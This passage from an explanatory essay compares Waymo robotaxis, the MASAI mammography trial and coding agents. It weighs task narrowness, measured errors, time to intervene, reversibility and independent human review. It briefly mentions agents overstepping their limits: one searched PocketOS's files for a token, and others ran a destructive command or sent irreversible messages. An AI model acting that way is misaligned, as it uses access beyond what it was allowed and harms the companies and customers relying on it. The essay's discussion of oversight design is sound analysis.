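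| Condition | Waymo's taxis | Breast screening in MASAI | A coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Driving in mapped areas | Looking for one disease in one kind of image | Anything the user asks for, within the agent's permissions |
| Measured error rate | Reported crashes, divided by miles | Missed cancers that appear later | Usually unknown outside tests |
| Time for a person to act | Almost none | No sudden takeover | Nine seconds or several days |
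| Reversible errors | Not injuries | Partly, if doctors find a missed cancer in time | Most edits, but not messages or leaks |
| Independent check | No person in the car | A radiologist for every woman | Depends on the company |

When a task is narrow, developers can test most of the situations that will arise and stop when one is too hard. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars deal with construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The cars had not yet had an incident at a freeway construction site in Phoenix, so the company could reduce the risk before anyone was hurt there.

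Agents do badly on this condition because of how they are designed. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure in advance. They add that testing behaviour over many steps costs too much for most companies that use agents. But a company can give a general agent a narrow job. An agent whose credentials only let it update the text on a help page is much closer to the mammography software than to the agent that searched PocketOS's files for a token.

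Measured error rates may be the condition that agents lack most. Cancer that screening misses tends to show up later, and doctors record it. Car crashes leave visible damage and police reports. But when an agent sets the wrong session length, there may be no sign of the error until an auditor finds it, and a company seldom knows how many of its agents' other decisions were just as bad.

Even the data on self-driving cars is incomplete, because companies must report crashes but not mileage. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which supplied its mileage voluntarily. Reports of incidents with AI agents also lack a measure of how much the agents were used.

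A trial like MASAI would be quicker to run on agents' code than on mammograms. MASAI, which was run in Sweden, took about 20 months to enrol its participants, and its final results came out in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined. A software company whose agents propose 5,000 changes a week would need only about 21 weeks to assign as many changes as MASAI had participants, each at random to either one reviewer or two. It would then need to audit a sample for faults that had not already come to light. It would also have to keep the agents' model and permissions fixed for those five months, which few companies would want to do while better models keep appearing.

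**Time to intervene** determines whether a person's loss of awareness matters. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 27 metres in the two seconds that a distracted driver might need to look up and react. A developer who has lost track of an agent's work can usually spend an hour working out what happened, because unfinished code can wait. The lumberjack effect should therefore be weaker for most coding work than for supervised driving.

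The trade-off is probably strong when an agent runs a live service. If the agent has handled every outage for a year and then causes one it cannot repair, people who barely remember how the system works have to take over while customers wait. Companies can prepare for this by having staff handle some outages by hand, as Bainbridge's call for more training implies. Practice helps little against a single destructive command, because people have time to react only if the system has a built-in delay like Railway's.

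The driving and screening results were good because error rates were low, not because the errors were reversible. Nobody can undo a serious injury, and a late diagnosis can be fatal. For agents, reversibility can matter more than a low error rate. Most of their actions appear reversible, so a company can tolerate more errors from an agent with good backups than Waymo could tolerate from a car. But some actions, such as emailing customers, are irreversible, and the agents that take them have usually had far less testing than Waymo's cars.

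The two fields differ in whether a person independently checks the AI. In MASAI, a radiologist examined the same image as the AI and could disagree with it. Waymo's cars had no one at the wheel, so the case for them depends much more on their measured crash rate. A company that cannot measure its agent's errors therefore has a stronger reason to keep an independent human reviewer, as in screening, than to go without one, as in driving.

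For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a model that rates every finished change for risk, one person who reads each change and a second who reads only the riskiest tenth. Both should see the code and the original request, as the radiologist sees the mammogram, and not only the agent's summary. Success would still depend on how well the model rates risk. In MASAI, a radiologist still read the mammogram when the AI scored a cancer too low, but if a company sends low-scoring changes straight to its customers, nobody reviews them first.
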